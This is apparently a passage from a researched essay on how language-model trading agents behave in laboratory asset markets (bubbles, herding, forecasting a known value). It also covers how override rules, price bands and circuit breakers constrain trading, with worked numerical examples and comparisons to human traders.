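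The shifts are in what the models wrote. Companies such as OpenAI don't make their models' internal activity available, so as a check, Xue fed the decisions of two of the models to a much smaller open model and found a similar narrowing in its activity. This indicates that the pattern in the text is real, but doesn't show what was happening inside the models that traded. When the models had to state their intended positions without explaining them, the positions identified the weeks before a low point with 86% accuracy for GPT-5.5, but only 59% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

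Another possible explanation is that the plans simply described falling prices, since a portfolio is usually already falling in the weeks before its lowest point. Four consecutive weeks also tend to resemble each other, which would make the plans less varied whatever happened next.

In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) studied trading platforms that they run themselves. They tested whether a small language model's internal activity could predict *liquidations*, in which the exchange closes a trade made with borrowed money because losses have used up too much of the trader's deposit. This happened to 205 of about 6,400 trades. They gave the model the same information that the trading agent had received, followed by the agent's order. The tenth of trades that this method rated riskiest included 71 of the 205 liquidations, compared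 with 57 for a method that used 25 simple facts about each trade.

Adding the small model's activity to the simple facts brought an improvement only after that model had processed the order itself. Barton and colleagues therefore recommend the method for checking orders that an agent has already written, and reject the description "the agent knew" because the activity came from a different model. Liquidation, like any other loss, is also a poor sign of irrationality.

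None of these studies separates irrationality from pessimism, risk-taking or an impending loss. Chen and colleagues steered sentiment and attention to risk, Zhu and colleagues steered willingness to take risks, and the last two studies predicted losses.

### An experiment that would separate them

A better experiment would use decisions whose rationality changes while everything else stays balanced. For example, a risk-neutral client should buy an asset that costs 90 and is equally likely to be priced at 106 or 80 next period, unless she has a bill of 90 to pay by then.

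| | Buys the asset | Puts the money in the bank |
|---|---|---|
| No bill to pay | Justified | Mistake |
| Bill of 90 due next period | Mistake | Justified |

The researcher would give a model files describing all four clients and look for activity that distinguishes the mistakes from the justified decisions. Both groups contain one buyer and one saver, and one client with a bill and one without, so they have the same average risk, chance of loss and price outlook. Adding up clues wouldn't separate the groups either, because if buying adds x to a score and having a bill adds y, each group's total is x + y.

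Half the files should also state that most clients made the same choice, half should include a columnist's praise for it, and half should report that the price later rose. Covering every combination would take 32 versions of the story. This would make it easy to recognise a feature that tracks the columnist's praise or the majority's choice.

Barton and colleagues' controls would be useful here too. The researcher should check the model's activity just before the point in the file where the client's action appears. Nobody could know by then whether she made a mistake, so any apparent signal would mean that the files contained an accidental clue. The researcher should also ask the model for something unrelated to mistakes, such as a summary, because a question about mistakes might lead it to compute an answer that it wouldn't otherwise represent.

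Even a clear signal might represent only "buys despite a bill, or saves without one", since large networks contain many such combinations. The researcher should therefore find the signal using clients with bills, then test it on different kinds of mistake, such as selling a winning investment when tax favours selling a losing one, or trading gold for silver, silver for copper, and then copper for gold. These mistakes have little in common with an unpaid bill except that the person fails to serve her own aims.

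Steering would show whether the model uses the signal. The researcher would strengthen the signal while the model advised clients on their plans. For comparison, the researcher would also strengthen the features that might be confused with the signal and make random changes of the same size. The table shows the expected results.

| Strengthened feature | Forecast of the price | Advice to a client who plans to buy | Advice to a client who plans to save |
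|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | Lower | Save instead | Go ahead |
| Risky | Same average, wider range | Save instead | Go ahead |
| About to lose | Lower if she buys | Save instead | Go ahead |
| Mistaken | Unchanged | Save instead | Buy instead |

Another pair of files would show which standard of rationality the feature matches. In both files, a client without bills correctly expects an average price of 93 and buys, but one client relies on good evidence and the other on her horoscope. Both purchases serve the buyer's aims given her beliefs. If the feature is active only for the client who relies on her horoscope, it responds to whether her beliefs were justified as well as to whether her choice fitted them.

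## How do AI traders behave when the asset's true value is known?

The clients in those files decide alone, but traders in a market change the prices everyone else faces. Economists study this in laboratory markets, where they invent an asset and choose its dividends, the interest rate and the rule that sets the price, so they can calculate the asset's fundamental value and measure how far the price strays from it. Several groups have recently repeated such experiments with language models in place of people.

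### Shares that will be redeemed for 14

*LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) used a market in which each trader starts with 100 units of cash and four shares. In each of 30 rounds, a share pays 0.4 or 1 with equal probability, and cash earns 5%. After the last round, the experimenters redeem every share for 14.

The fundamental value is 14 in every round. In the last round, a share brings in an average of 0.7 plus the 14, for a total of 14.7, and 14 in cash grows to the same amount. If the price will be 14 in the last round, the same calculation gives a value of 14 in the round before, and so on back to the first round.

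People who trade in this market tend to produce large bubbles, but most of the models did not. The table shows results for markets of 20 copies of the same model and for 19 markets of people. The typical error is the square root of the average squared gap between the price and 14.

| Traders | Typical error | What the price did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 | Stayed close to 14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | Stayed close to 14 |
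| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.8 | Fell well below 14, then recovered |
| Mistral Large | 2.4 | Small bubble, then a fall below 14 |
| Grok-2 | 4.2 | Modest bubble and crash |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 | Rose steadily without a crash |
| People (average price) | 20.7 | Large bubble and crash |

Henning and colleagues also ran three markets with four copies of each model. Prices stayed near 14 in two of them, and the third had a bubble that peaked lower than the bubbles in the human markets.

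The instructions gave the models the redemption price and warned that shares bought for more than 14 near the end might bring in only 14. The models didn't have to work out the value themselves, so the result is weaker evidence that they can value an asset. But the human traders received matching instructions and still bid the price up, so knowing the value isn't enough to prevent a bubble.

Whether a model counts as rational here also depends on the test. A forecaster with rational expectations should make errors that average zero and can't be predicted from her earlier errors or her forecasts. GPT-3.5's forecasts were biased at every horizon, yet its copies were the most likely to pass the test that compares each error with the previous one. A forecaster who is always about 2 too high can pass that test, because her errors vary unpredictably around 2. GPT-4o had the smallest average error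 for the current round, but most of its copies made errors that were predictable from their forecasts.

### Six forecasters and a value of 60

Saxena and colleagues left more for the models to work out. Six participants each advise a pension fund, which buys more of the asset when its adviser forecasts a higher price. They know that the asset pays 3 per period on average and that the bank pays 5%, so they can calculate the value of 60, but nobody tells them what it is. The market runs for 50 periods, and the forecasts determine the price:

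price now = (average forecast of the next price + 3) / 1.05

If all six forecast 60, the price is 63/1.05 = 60. If all six forecast 90, it is 93/1.05 = 88.6, so a mistaken forecast turns out nearly right when everyone shares it. To keep the price well above 60, the participants must keep raising their forecasts.

The models earned points for accurate forecasts and none for trading profits. A perfect forecast earned 1,300 points, an error of e reduced that by about 26.5 × e², and an error of 7 or more earned zero. The models saw past prices, their own past forecasts and their earnings, and had to write down their reasoning before giving each forecast.

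Saxena and colleagues counted a bubble whenever the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods in a row. They called it *speculative* if the excess over 60 grew significantly faster than 5% per period, the rate at which a rational bubble would grow. To detect bias, they fitted the equation

price = a + b × forecast

to each participant's record. An unbiased forecaster has a = 0 and b = 1. Someone whose forecasts always stray twice as far from 60 as the price does would have a = 30 and b = 0.5.

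Each of 15 models took part in between 6 and 20 markets, with six copies of the same model in each market. The human results come from an experiment that Cars Hommes and others published in 2008.

| Forecasters | Markets with a bubble | Average highest price | Share of bubbles that were speculative | Biased forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 83% | 790 | 80% | 69% |
| OLMO-Think | 100% | 954 | 71% | 95% |
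| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 919 | 95% | 75% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 913 | 100% | 83% |
| o3 | 100% | 810 | 17% | 22% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40% | 428 | 100% | 40% |
| Seven other models | 0% | 61–95 | – | 79–100% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 61 | – | 25% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0% | 60 | – | 3% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0% | 60 | – | 0% |

Five models formed bubbles, and three stayed at or very near the true value of 60. The other seven avoided bubbles but were not rational forecasters. GPT-4.1's price averaged almost exactly 60, but it kept swinging around that level, and 81% of the forecasters were biased. GPT-4o Mini overpriced the asset by 26% on average.

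Qwen3-14B came closest to the human results, but its bubbles peaked sooner and deflated more slowly. Its prices took 7 periods to peak and another 9 to halve, while prices in the human markets took about 16 periods to peak and then halved in about 3.

Only one of o3's six bubbles counted as speculative, but this does not mean that the other five were rational bubbles. o3's bubbles took about eight periods to peak, whereas an excess growing by 5% per period would need about 52 periods to rise from 60 to 750. The test uses only the periods before the rise first slows, so a sudden jump may leave too little data for a significant result.

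### Did the models remember the experiment?

The human experiment was nearly two decades old when Saxena and colleagues repeated it, so the models' training data could have included accounts of it. To check, the researchers searched the models' written reasoning for words linked to the experiment, such as the name "Hommes". They also showed each model the instructions and asked it to identify the experiment and say what the results were and how high the bubbles went.

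Five models showed signs of leakage. o3, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash identified the original paper and its main finding, and Gemini-2.5-Flash identified only the finding. None gave the correct height of the bubbles. They generally put the peak between 100 and 300, but the actual peaks approached 1,000.

Saxena and colleagues conclude that leakage doesn't drive their main results. This is convincing for the bubbles, because four of the five models that formed them showed no sign of leakage. It is less certain for the forecasts of 60, because all three models that stayed at or near 60 showed some knowledge of the experiment. Still, a model copying the published result would have forecast a bubble, and neither o3 nor GPT-4.1 settled at 60, although both also recognised the experiment.

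### One newcomer among five trend followers

Some markets contained five copies of Qwen3-14B and one copy of either GPT-5 Mini or Gemini-3-Flash. Qwen3-14B behaves as a *trend follower*, a trader who expects recent price movements to continue. The other model began by forecasting the fundamental value of 60, as it did when trading only with copies of itself. When the price climbed away from 60, it stopped forecasting the fundamental value and began to follow the trend too.

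A forecaster who is right about the asset's value earns nothing if the price is far from it. Suppose the newcomer has forecast a price of 60 for today, and the five others now forecast 300 for tomorrow. Even if the newcomer also forecasts 60 for tomorrow, the average forecast is 260 and today's price is 263/1.05, or about 250, so its forecast for today is about 190 too low. Anyone who wants points should stop forecasting 60 when the others forecast prices this high, so the switch was rational.

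It didn't give the newcomers rational expectations, however, which would require a different forecast in each market. The right forecast is 60 among six forecasters who all expect 60, but among five trend followers it is whatever price their trend-following will produce. A newcomer who met this standard would make almost no errors and earn close to 1,300 points per period.

Gemini-3-Flash averaged 535.5 points and GPT-5 Mini 320.1. A forecaster could earn Gemini's average by being exactly right in 41% of periods and wrong by 7 or more in the rest. For GPT-5 Mini's average, the figure is 25%. Gemini outscored the trend followers it had joined, which averaged 387.9 points. GPT-5 Mini scored below the ones it had joined, which averaged 405.8, although it would have earned very little by sticking to 60 during a bubble.

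Gemini, the more successful newcomer, also made the market less stable. With Gemini in the group, bubbles peaked after 6.1 periods and the price halved in 5.9, compared with 6.6 and 8.6 for six copies of Qwen3-14B. GPT-5 Mini blended the trend with more cautious forecasts, which delayed the peak to 9.2 periods. Gemini's forecasts were another sensible choice by one trader that didn't correct the market.

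Similar adaptation probably explains the bubbles that formed when Saxena and colleagues put six different models in one market. Only two of the six form bubbles on their own, but 52% of the 50 runs had one. The price rose above about 655, which would have been impossible if GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash had kept forecasting 60. Some of these bubbles came after 25 fairly calm periods. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) makes the related argument that using a variety of underlying models doesn't stop agents from herding if they all respond to the same environment.

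### Recognition or feedback?

A very simple program would have made the same switch as the newcomers. It could keep two rules, "forecast 60" and "add the last price change to the last price", and use whichever had made smaller errors recently. Economists have used such *heuristic switching models* to describe human forecasters since the 1990s. The program has no representation of the other participants, so the switch alone does not show that the newcomers recognised the other forecasters' irrationality and took advantage of it.

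GPT-5 Mini could be doing something similar. Its written reasoning focused first on fundamental value, then on a mix of value and trend, and finally on extrapolation alone, as one might expect from a forecaster that responds to its own errors.

Gemini instead described how the other participants seemed to be making their forecasts, predicted their next forecasts and based its own on those. Its higher earnings are some evidence that this reasoning helped. But Gemini also had an unfair advantage, because it sometimes cited the price equation, which the experimenters had never given it. Anyone who knows that forecasts determine prices has an obvious reason to think about other people's forecasts.

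The model writes its reasoning before its forecast, so the reasoning can influence the number. But it may also leave out what mattered or give a plausible reason for a number the model would have given anyway. One test would be to replace "the others are extrapolating" with "the others are returning to 60", leave the prices unchanged and see whether the forecast falls. Another would be to tell the newcomer about the five trend followers before the first period. If it can work out what such traders will do, it should raise its forecasts before it has lost any points. In the experiment it knew nothing about the others at first, so its early forecasts of 60 aren't evidence that it lacks this ability.

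Even taken at face value, Gemini's reasoning shows only that it predicted the others' behaviour. A forecaster can expect people to extrapolate without thinking that they are wrong to do so. In this market they may not be entirely wrong, since the price does rise when everyone forecasts a rise. To show that Gemini also represents whether their forecasts are rational, a researcher would need to find that it distinguishes between two groups that behave identically when only one has good reason to.

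### Following one's own evidence too closely

The newcomer joined the trend followers because their forecasts set the price. A trader may also want to follow others because their orders reveal what they know. Hansen and Lee (2026), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, tested whether language models follow others for this second reason. Both work in the Federal Reserve System, where a common worry is that AI traders will all buy or all sell at the same time.

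Hansen and Lee repeated a 2009 experiment on 32 finance professionals in London, this time with four AI models as the traders: two versions of Claude, Llama 3 and Nova Pro. An asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal odds, and its price starts at 50. Each trader gets a private signal, white for 100 and blue for 0, that is right 70% of the time. Before seeing the signal, each trader says what it would do in either case. The computer then picks one trader to act, the others see the order, and a *market maker*, who sets the price, adjusts it in response. Hansen and Lee call a decision "rational" if the trader would buy on white and sell on blue. They averaged the results of the four models.

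In one version of the experiment, the market maker knows that every trader has a signal. The price then reflects everything that past orders reveal, so traders always do best by following their own signal. The models did so in 61% of decisions and the professionals in 46%.

In another version, the market maker thinks that there is probably no news and that most orders are random, so the price moves too little. The traders know that the market maker is wrong. After several purchases, the asset may be worth more than its price even to a trader with a blue signal, whose best decision is then to buy anyway. Economists call this optimal herding. The models made "rational" decisions 97% of the time, compared with 51% for the professionals. Herding was the best choice in 37% of the models' decisions, but they never herded. The professionals herded in only 4% of their decisions.

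A model could score as perfectly rational while repeatedly making the wrong choice for one of the two signals. In one market, the price was 62 after four purchases and one sale. Claude 3.7 ignored those orders and reasoned that the asset was worth 70 with a white signal and 30 with a blue one, so it would buy on white and sell on blue. A trader who took the orders into account would have valued the asset at 96 with a white signal and 83 with a blue one, and bought either way.

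The same shortcut caused mistakes in the version where herding is never best. After four sales pushed the price down to 15.52, two AI traders were ready to buy even with a blue signal. One explained that 30 was more than 15.52, although the run of sales was strong evidence that the asset was worthless. The models traded against the crowd like this in 9% of their decisions. Their independence seems to come largely from neglecting other traders' information, so it is poor evidence that they can tell a foolish crowd from a well-informed one.

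After Hansen and Lee told the models when herding was best, the models followed the crowd in 47% of decisions, and their average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15 units. They still missed many opportunities, since herding was now best in 82% of decisions. In this version, too, the experimenters had decided what was rational, and the models only had to follow instructions.

The explanations are more informative here than in Gemini's case, because "worth 70 or 30" predicts specific trades, including mistaken ones. But Hansen and Lee caution that a model's stated reasoning may not be what produced its decision. Llama 3's results are a reason for this caution. When herding could be optimal, it made the same choices as the two Claude models, but only about 4% of its explanations used the calculation that appeared in 99% of the Claude models' explanations.

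Changing the colours of the signals also changed some of the decisions. The models followed their signals as reliably as before when green meant good news and red meant bad. When Hansen and Lee reversed the colours and explained the new meaning, the share of "rational" decisions fell to 51%. Claude 3.5 got every decision backwards, while the more advanced Claude 3.7 was unaffected. The colours would not affect a trader who understood the instructions and reasoned only from them.

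Hansen and Lee also simulated longer markets in which every trader maximises expected profit. The typical price reached the true value faster than when traders followed only their own signals. But the average error never disappeared, because in a few markets the first signals were wrong and everyone followed them. Following them was each trader's best choice given her evidence, but it left the price badly wrong.

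### Why the results differ

These experiments appear to conflict. The models Henning and colleagues tested mostly kept prices near the asset's true value. In the study by Saxena and colleagues, a third of the models formed huge bubbles. The models Hansen and Lee tested ignored the crowd even when they should have followed it.

Part of the explanation is that the experiments reward different things. A trader who pays 30 for a share that will be redeemed for 14 loses money unless she can sell it in time, and she knows when the market will end. The forecasters in the market with a value of 60 put no money at risk and earn the most by predicting the future price accurately, however far it is from 60. There is also no redemption to tie the price to that value. In Hansen and Lee's experiment, the price comes from a formula that uses orders as evidence about the asset's value, and each market lasts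 only eight periods, so there is much less of a trend to follow.

More capable models don't always produce fewer bubbles. According to Saxena and colleagues, a model forms bubbles if it is good enough at mathematics to extrapolate a curve and relies on the result, but is not quite good enough to settle on the true value of 60. They could test the effect of reasoning directly with Qwen3-14B, because its step-by-step reasoning can be turned on and off. Reasoning made the model better at following a trend but didn't lead it to check whether the trend was justified. With reasoning, all 20 markets had bubbles, 19 of them speculative. Without it, none of 40 markets had a speculative bubble, although 90% of the forecasters were still biased. When the researchers told the version without reasoning to look for accelerating trends, bubbles formed in 52% of markets.

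The wording of the instructions and the randomness of a model's answers can also affect the results. Saxena and colleagues varied the randomness and the length of the models' memory, and Qwen3-14B still formed a bubble in nearly every market. But Hansen and Lee report that in similar experiments by Matteo Muntoni in 2025, whether AI forecasters kept prices more stable than people do depended on such settings.

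All of these experiments used general-purpose language models. The results may not carry over to agents that learn to trade from rewards, such as Aldridge's herd-followers, which are rewarded for chasing trends. They also provide little evidence about the strongest current models. Saxena and colleagues tested no version of Claude or Grok, and the best performers in their study were small, fast models such as GPT-5 Mini. None of the three studies includes GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. Models that strong would probably forecast 60 among copies of themselves, but Gemini's behaviour among the trend followers suggests that they might still join and profit from a bubble that others had started.

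## What can rules that override a trading model capture?

A firm that doesn't want its trading model to buy during a bubble could use an *override rule*, an instruction outside the learned model that blocks, changes or replaces the model's output when a stated condition holds. For example, a rule might cancel every order above a certain price, whatever the model forecasts. If the model has no standard of rationality, its owners might be able to add one this way.

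Some rules are *formal constraints*, which block choices that would be mistakes for a trader with almost any goal. Others are *thresholds* on something easy to observe, such as a price move or the size of a position, used as a proxy for what worries the rule-maker. Firms can also give a language model *instructions in words*. These are a borderline case, because the model has to interpret the rules that are supposed to control it.

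| Rule | Example | Who supplies the norm? | What must the system detect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal constraint | Never pay more for something when an identical one is cheaper | Anyone who assumes that traders prefer more money to less | That two sets of payments are identical, or that one is never worse |
| Threshold | Don't buy above 70 | Whoever chose the number | Whether the price is above 70 |
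| Instruction in words | "Ignore recent trends" | Whoever wrote the instruction | What counts as a trend, and what ignoring it involves |

### Trades that no forecast could justify

Suppose two contracts both cost 85. The first pays 100 if the economy booms and 80 if it slumps, while the second pays 100 in a boom and 70 in a slump. Buying the second is a *dominated* choice, because the first pays at least as much in either case and more in a slump. A program can block this purchase without forecasting the economy or knowing how its owner feels about risk. The subtraction that exposed the mispricing of 3Com and Palm is a similar check.

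Even these rules have exceptions. A ban on buying Palm shares would have stopped a trader who had sold borrowed Palm shares from closing her position. She had to return Palm shares, and she couldn't use 3Com shares for that until the handover, even though each cost less than a Palm share and entitled its owner to more than one.

In a laboratory, a formal constraint can do quite a lot. Take Henning and colleagues' market, where a share pays 0.4 or 1 per round and 14 at the end, and cash earns 5%, but suppose it lasts only 20 rounds. In the last round, a share can bring in at most 1 + 14 = 15. A buyer who pays more than 15/1.05 = 14.29 would therefore have done better to keep her cash, whichever dividend comes. If every trader obeys this limit, nobody can resell a share for more than 14.29 in the last round. A share bought one round earlier is then worth at most (1 + 14.29)/1.05 = 14.56. Repeating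 the calculation gives a limit for every round:

highest defensible price = 20 − 6/1.05^n

where n is the number of rounds left, including the current one. In the first round, the limit is 17.74.

This limit is loose, since the fundamental value is only 14. Before the last round, it also holds only if everyone else obeys it. If an unconstrained buyer will pay 25 tomorrow, paying 20 today can be sensible. The asset that pays 3 per period forever has no last round from which to start the calculation, so no formal constraint rules out buying it at 90. Formal constraints rarely block sound trades, but they also fail to block most unsound ones.

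### A cap of 70

Thresholds catch more bad trades but also block more good ones. Suppose a risk manager knows that the asset pays 3 and the bank pays 5%, so the fundamental value is 60. She tells the system not to buy above 70, which leaves room for error in her estimate. The table shows how the cap works for a risk-neutral client who plans to hold the asset forever.

| Expected dividend | Fundamental value | Price | What the cap does | Is the purchase sound? |
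|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60 | 90 | Blocks it | No |
| 3 | 60 | 68 | Allows it | No |
| 4.5 | 90 | 80 | Blocks it | Yes |
| 2 | 40 | 65 | Allows it | No |

Once the expected dividend rises to 4.5, a client who pays 80 earns 4.5/80, or about 5.6% per period, which is more than the bank pays. The cap still blocks her purchase because it was only a substitute for comparing the price with the value, and the value has risen.

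The manager could tie the cap to the dividend. A cap of 70 is 23.3 times a dividend of 3, so if the dividend rose to 4.5, the cap would rise to 105. But if the company sells a building, pays 4.5 once and then goes back to paying 3, the asset is now worth only 60 + 1.5/1.05 = 61.43, and the new rule still allows purchases at up to 105. She could add an exception for temporary increases, but the system would then have to forecast later dividends. If the accounts might be false, it would also have to judge whether they were reliable. She would need another adjustment for changes in the interest rate.

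She also has to decide what to do about clients who plan to resell. To exempt the buyer with good evidence of a higher price but still block the one with the horoscope, the system must assess what each knows.

The rule now amounts to "don't buy above 70 unless the asset is worth more or the client has good reason to expect a profitable resale". Applying it requires the judgement that the cap was meant to replace. If the manager uses the learned model to decide when an exception applies, the rule is no longer an independent check on the model's orders.

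### Open texture and broken legs

Hart thought that every general rule runs into this difficulty sooner or later. His example was a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. It clearly excludes cars, but it is less clear whether it excludes a child's electric toy car. Hart called this feature of rules *open texture*. He thought it arises partly because rule-makers can't foresee every situation, and partly because they haven't decided what they want in the ones they don't foresee.

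The cap of 70 has both problems. The manager didn't foresee the higher dividend, and she may never have asked herself whether the cap was there to prevent overpaying or to limit how much a client could lose per share. She didn't need to choose while the value was 60. At a value of 90, preventing overpayment is a reason to raise the cap, but limiting the loss per share is a reason to keep it. A system couldn't learn which purpose she should prefer from any amount of market data.

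Hart still saw a use for rules. Unlike Kripke's sceptic, he thought most cases are clear, and he pointed out that a rule ending in "unless" is still a rule. The cap works well on ordinary days, but during bubbles and crashes people often disagree about whether the situation is ordinary.

The psychologist Paul Meehl described a similar problem with statistical formulas in the 1950s. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then his doctor reports that he has broken his leg. No sensible person would still predict 90%. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are so rare that none occurred in the data behind it. The rise in the dividend is likewise a fact that should change the decision but that the cap leaves out.

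The obvious remedy is to let a person overrule the cap when she spots a broken leg, but people can see broken legs where there are none. Meehl was wary of casual exceptions. When he reviewed about 20 comparisons between formulas and clinicians' judgement, the formulas did at least as well in nearly all of them.

Suppose the cap gives the wrong answer in 5 of 100 cases. A reviewer who corrects all 5 but also makes unjustified exceptions in 10 of the other 95 doubles the errors from 5 to 10. In 1999, many investors thought the internet justified setting aside the usual limits on share prices. An exception needs good evidence whether a reviewer or a machine makes the decision.

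### When exchanges stop trading

Stock exchanges apply thresholds to entire markets, and their experience shows how such rules perform under stress. American exchanges adopted new thresholds after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. Moise and Flaherty (2017) recount in *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Associated Events* that, during 20 minutes of the crash, investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% above or below those at the start of that period. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

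Under the replacement system, computers average a share's price over the previous five minutes and set a band around the result. If the average is 60 and the band is 5% on each side, nobody may trade below 57 or above 63. If orders stay at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the exchange pauses trading for five minutes and then reopens with an auction. The 15-second wait is meant to separate a momentary shortage of buyers or sellers from a more lasting change. The rule therefore distinguishes price moves by how long they last, not by whether anybody has a good reason for them.

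These bands are still in use. According to the LULD Plan's *LULD 2025 Annual Report*, they apply from 9:30 to 4:00 to nearly all listed American shares and funds, with one set of percentages for large companies and selected funds and another for the rest. They don't cover options. A separate rule, called a *circuit breaker*, halts the entire market. In 2017, according to an early draft of *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017), a fall in the S&P 500 index of 7% or 13% from the previous close stopped trading for 15 minutes, unless it came late in the day. A fall of 20% closed the market until the next day.

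Both rules faced a severe test on Monday 24 August 2015. *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015), a research note by the SEC, the American market regulator, reports that the most heavily traded fund tracking the S&P 500 was already down more than 5% before the market opened. During the day, the price bands set off 1,278 halts. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products (mostly funds that trade like shares) and 220 were in other securities, according to SEC figures in InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. The affected products were halted more than three times each on average, while 80% of exchange-traded products had no halts.

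The market-wide halt, set to trigger at a 7% fall, never came, although it probably should have by that standard. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reprints the SEC note's summary, explains why. At the low point, the shares held by the S&P 500 fund had lost 8% of their value at current prices, but the official index had fallen only 5.2% because it used Friday's closing prices for stocks that hadn't yet started trading on the New York Stock Exchange. It isn't clear that a halt would have helped, though, since the fund hit its low by 9:35 and was back above its opening price by 9:40.

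The rules for single securities also missed some of the largest falls. Shares in six of the 41 biggest companies fell by more than 20% soon after they opened, but trading paused in only one of the six. InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24* quotes a complaint that five-minute pauses did not give the underlying markets time to settle, so some securities quickly stopped trading again.

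Part of the problem was that if a security had no opening trade, the system based its first bands of the day on the midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell, which could be far from any realistic price. According to the SEC, the exchanges found that most halts occurred in securities with no trade in the opening auction, and they changed the method in July 2016.

China's experience was worse. In January 2016, it introduced a market-wide rule that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. On 4 January, the first day of the new rule, the index fell 5%, and seven minutes after trading resumed it was down 7%. Three days later it happened again, and the session lasted half an hour. The regulator suspended the rule that day.

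### How a halt changes trading before it happens

China's rule may have caused some of the selling that triggered it. The 2017 draft by Chen and colleagues shows how this could happen even if nobody panics. Suppose an optimist thinks a share is worth 100 and a pessimist thinks it is worth 90. If they are equally rich and trade freely, the price settles at about 95. The optimist borrows to buy more shares than he could otherwise afford. This is safe enough as long as he can sell them when the price falls.

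If trading halted, the optimist couldn't sell his shares to limit his losses, and he might be unable to repay the loan. He must therefore have paid off his debts by the time the market closes, and the price must have fallen to 90, the level at which the pessimist will buy the shares he no longer can. As the price nears the threshold, he starts selling early, which pushes it closer still, a pattern economists call the *magnet effect*. The effect is strongest when the pessimist has little money. If she owns a tenth of the total wealth, the price without a halt is about 99, so it has further to fall to reach 90.

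In the published version, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) support the model with market data showing that prices swing more and trading surges as a halt approaches. Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, had already argued that the prospect of a halt makes people trade earlier than they would like, which can increase the price swings the halt is meant to calm. He also argued that when a halt covers both a large market and a smaller one linked to it, traders move from the large market to the small one, where prices become more volatile.

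Someone who saw only prices and orders might mistake the optimist's selling for panic, but it is a sensible response to the rule. Because traders respond to the rule, a rule-maker can't choose the threshold by counting how often prices fell that far in the past. According to the 2017 draft, records from before a halt existed can severely understate how often it will trigger, which is another case of the Lucas critique. A designer might do better by basing the halt on volatility instead of the price level, which weakens the magnet effect in the model of *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*.

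A circuit breaker makes people worse off when it stops them from sharing risks, but it may help when it stops irrational speculation. According to a 2023 paper abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are "circuit breakers" overrated?* (2023), the overall effect can be positive or negative, depending on which motive for trading matters more. The rule's designers therefore need to know how much of the trading is irrational, and they can't learn that from the threshold.

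### Buying time

Defenders of trading halts can argue that halts don't need to identify irrationality. Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, compare some crashes to bank runs and describe circuit breakers as the standard tool for containing them. In a run, each investor sells because she expects the others to sell. This can happen even when everyone is rational, and correctly diagnosing every trader wouldn't stop it. A pause could give investors time to find out that the others aren't selling. The draft by Chen and colleagues also cites Greenwald and Stein's 1991 argument that halts can help information reach traders.

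Evidence from American trading pauses gives this defence some support. Moise and Flaherty found that after a pause, prices tended to return to the band that had applied before it. This suggests that many pauses interrupt a temporary shortage of orders, although some follow real changes in value. The exchanges attributed most pauses to such shortages, but they didn't all define a shortage the same way. The newer system also didn't reduce the number of cancelled trades compared with the simpler pauses it replaced.

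A trading halt helps only if the extra time gives traders something they lacked, so the case for one is much stronger when a gap suddenly opens in the order book than when traders are responding to bad news. After the American market-wide halts of March 2020, Chen asked in an MIT Sloan article whether it had been necessary to stop trading so often during a major shock to the economy. A short pause also does little against a bubble that grows for two years, because the people who were buying before the pause can buy again afterwards.

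### Fourteen models in a market with a value of 14

A language model may be able to assess reasons, which a threshold can't, if someone tells it which reasons count. Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, tested such instructions in a version of the market that redeems each share for 14. It lasted 20 rounds, after three practice rounds. They told each agent that it was a rational trader who wanted only to maximise final wealth, and that the share's fundamental value was always exactly 14.

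Ouyang and Sui used 14 models from several companies. Most markets contained 20 copies of one model, and others contained 12 copies each of two models. In every round, each agent updated a file of plans and a file of lessons learned, forecast the price up to ten rounds ahead, and then placed its orders. The software cancelled any order to sell shares an agent didn't own or to spend cash it didn't have. Such limits are also override rules, but they only block orders that can't be carried out.

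Although every agent knew the value, some of the markets had large bubbles. The typical gap between the price and the value of 14 was about 0.03 for DeepSeek V3, but 10.3 for GPT-4o Mini and 10.7 for Llama 3.1 70B. The newer Llama 3.3 70B had a gap of only 0.2. For GPT-4o the gap was 5.3, whereas Henning and colleagues had found a gap of less than 1 in a very similar market, so seemingly minor details of the set-up can greatly affect the result.

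Ouyang and Sui report that the agents showed the disposition effect. When the last price was above the average price an agent had paid, the agent was 5 percentage points more likely to sell more than it bought. Controlling for the agent's own forecasts and for differences between agents, rounds and markets reduced the figure to 3.3 points.

They present this as a human error that the models have inherited, but their evidence for an error is weaker than it looks. They treated the shares that each agent received at the start as if it had bought them for 14. Any price above that was also above the fundamental value, so selling those shares at a gain made sense. Taking the agents' forecasts into account reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. There was also only one kind of share, so no agent had to choose between selling a winner and selling a loser.

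The evidence that the agents followed trends is clearer. After a 10% price rise, they forecast about 4 percentage points more growth over the next ten rounds than they otherwise would have, though the value never changed. They also acted on their forecasts more consistently than human investors do. The forecasts had some basis, since a surplus of buy orders in one round tended to raise the price in the next. But they kept the agents focused on the trend instead of the value given in their instructions.

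### Scoring the agents' reasons

To find out why the bubbles formed, Ouyang and Sui had another language model, from DeepSeek, read the agents' plans and lessons. It scored each text from 0 to 1 on each of 20 mechanisms from research on bubbles, including herding, overconfidence, loss aversion and the hope of reselling at a higher price. They then compared rounds in which the price was above 14 with the other rounds.

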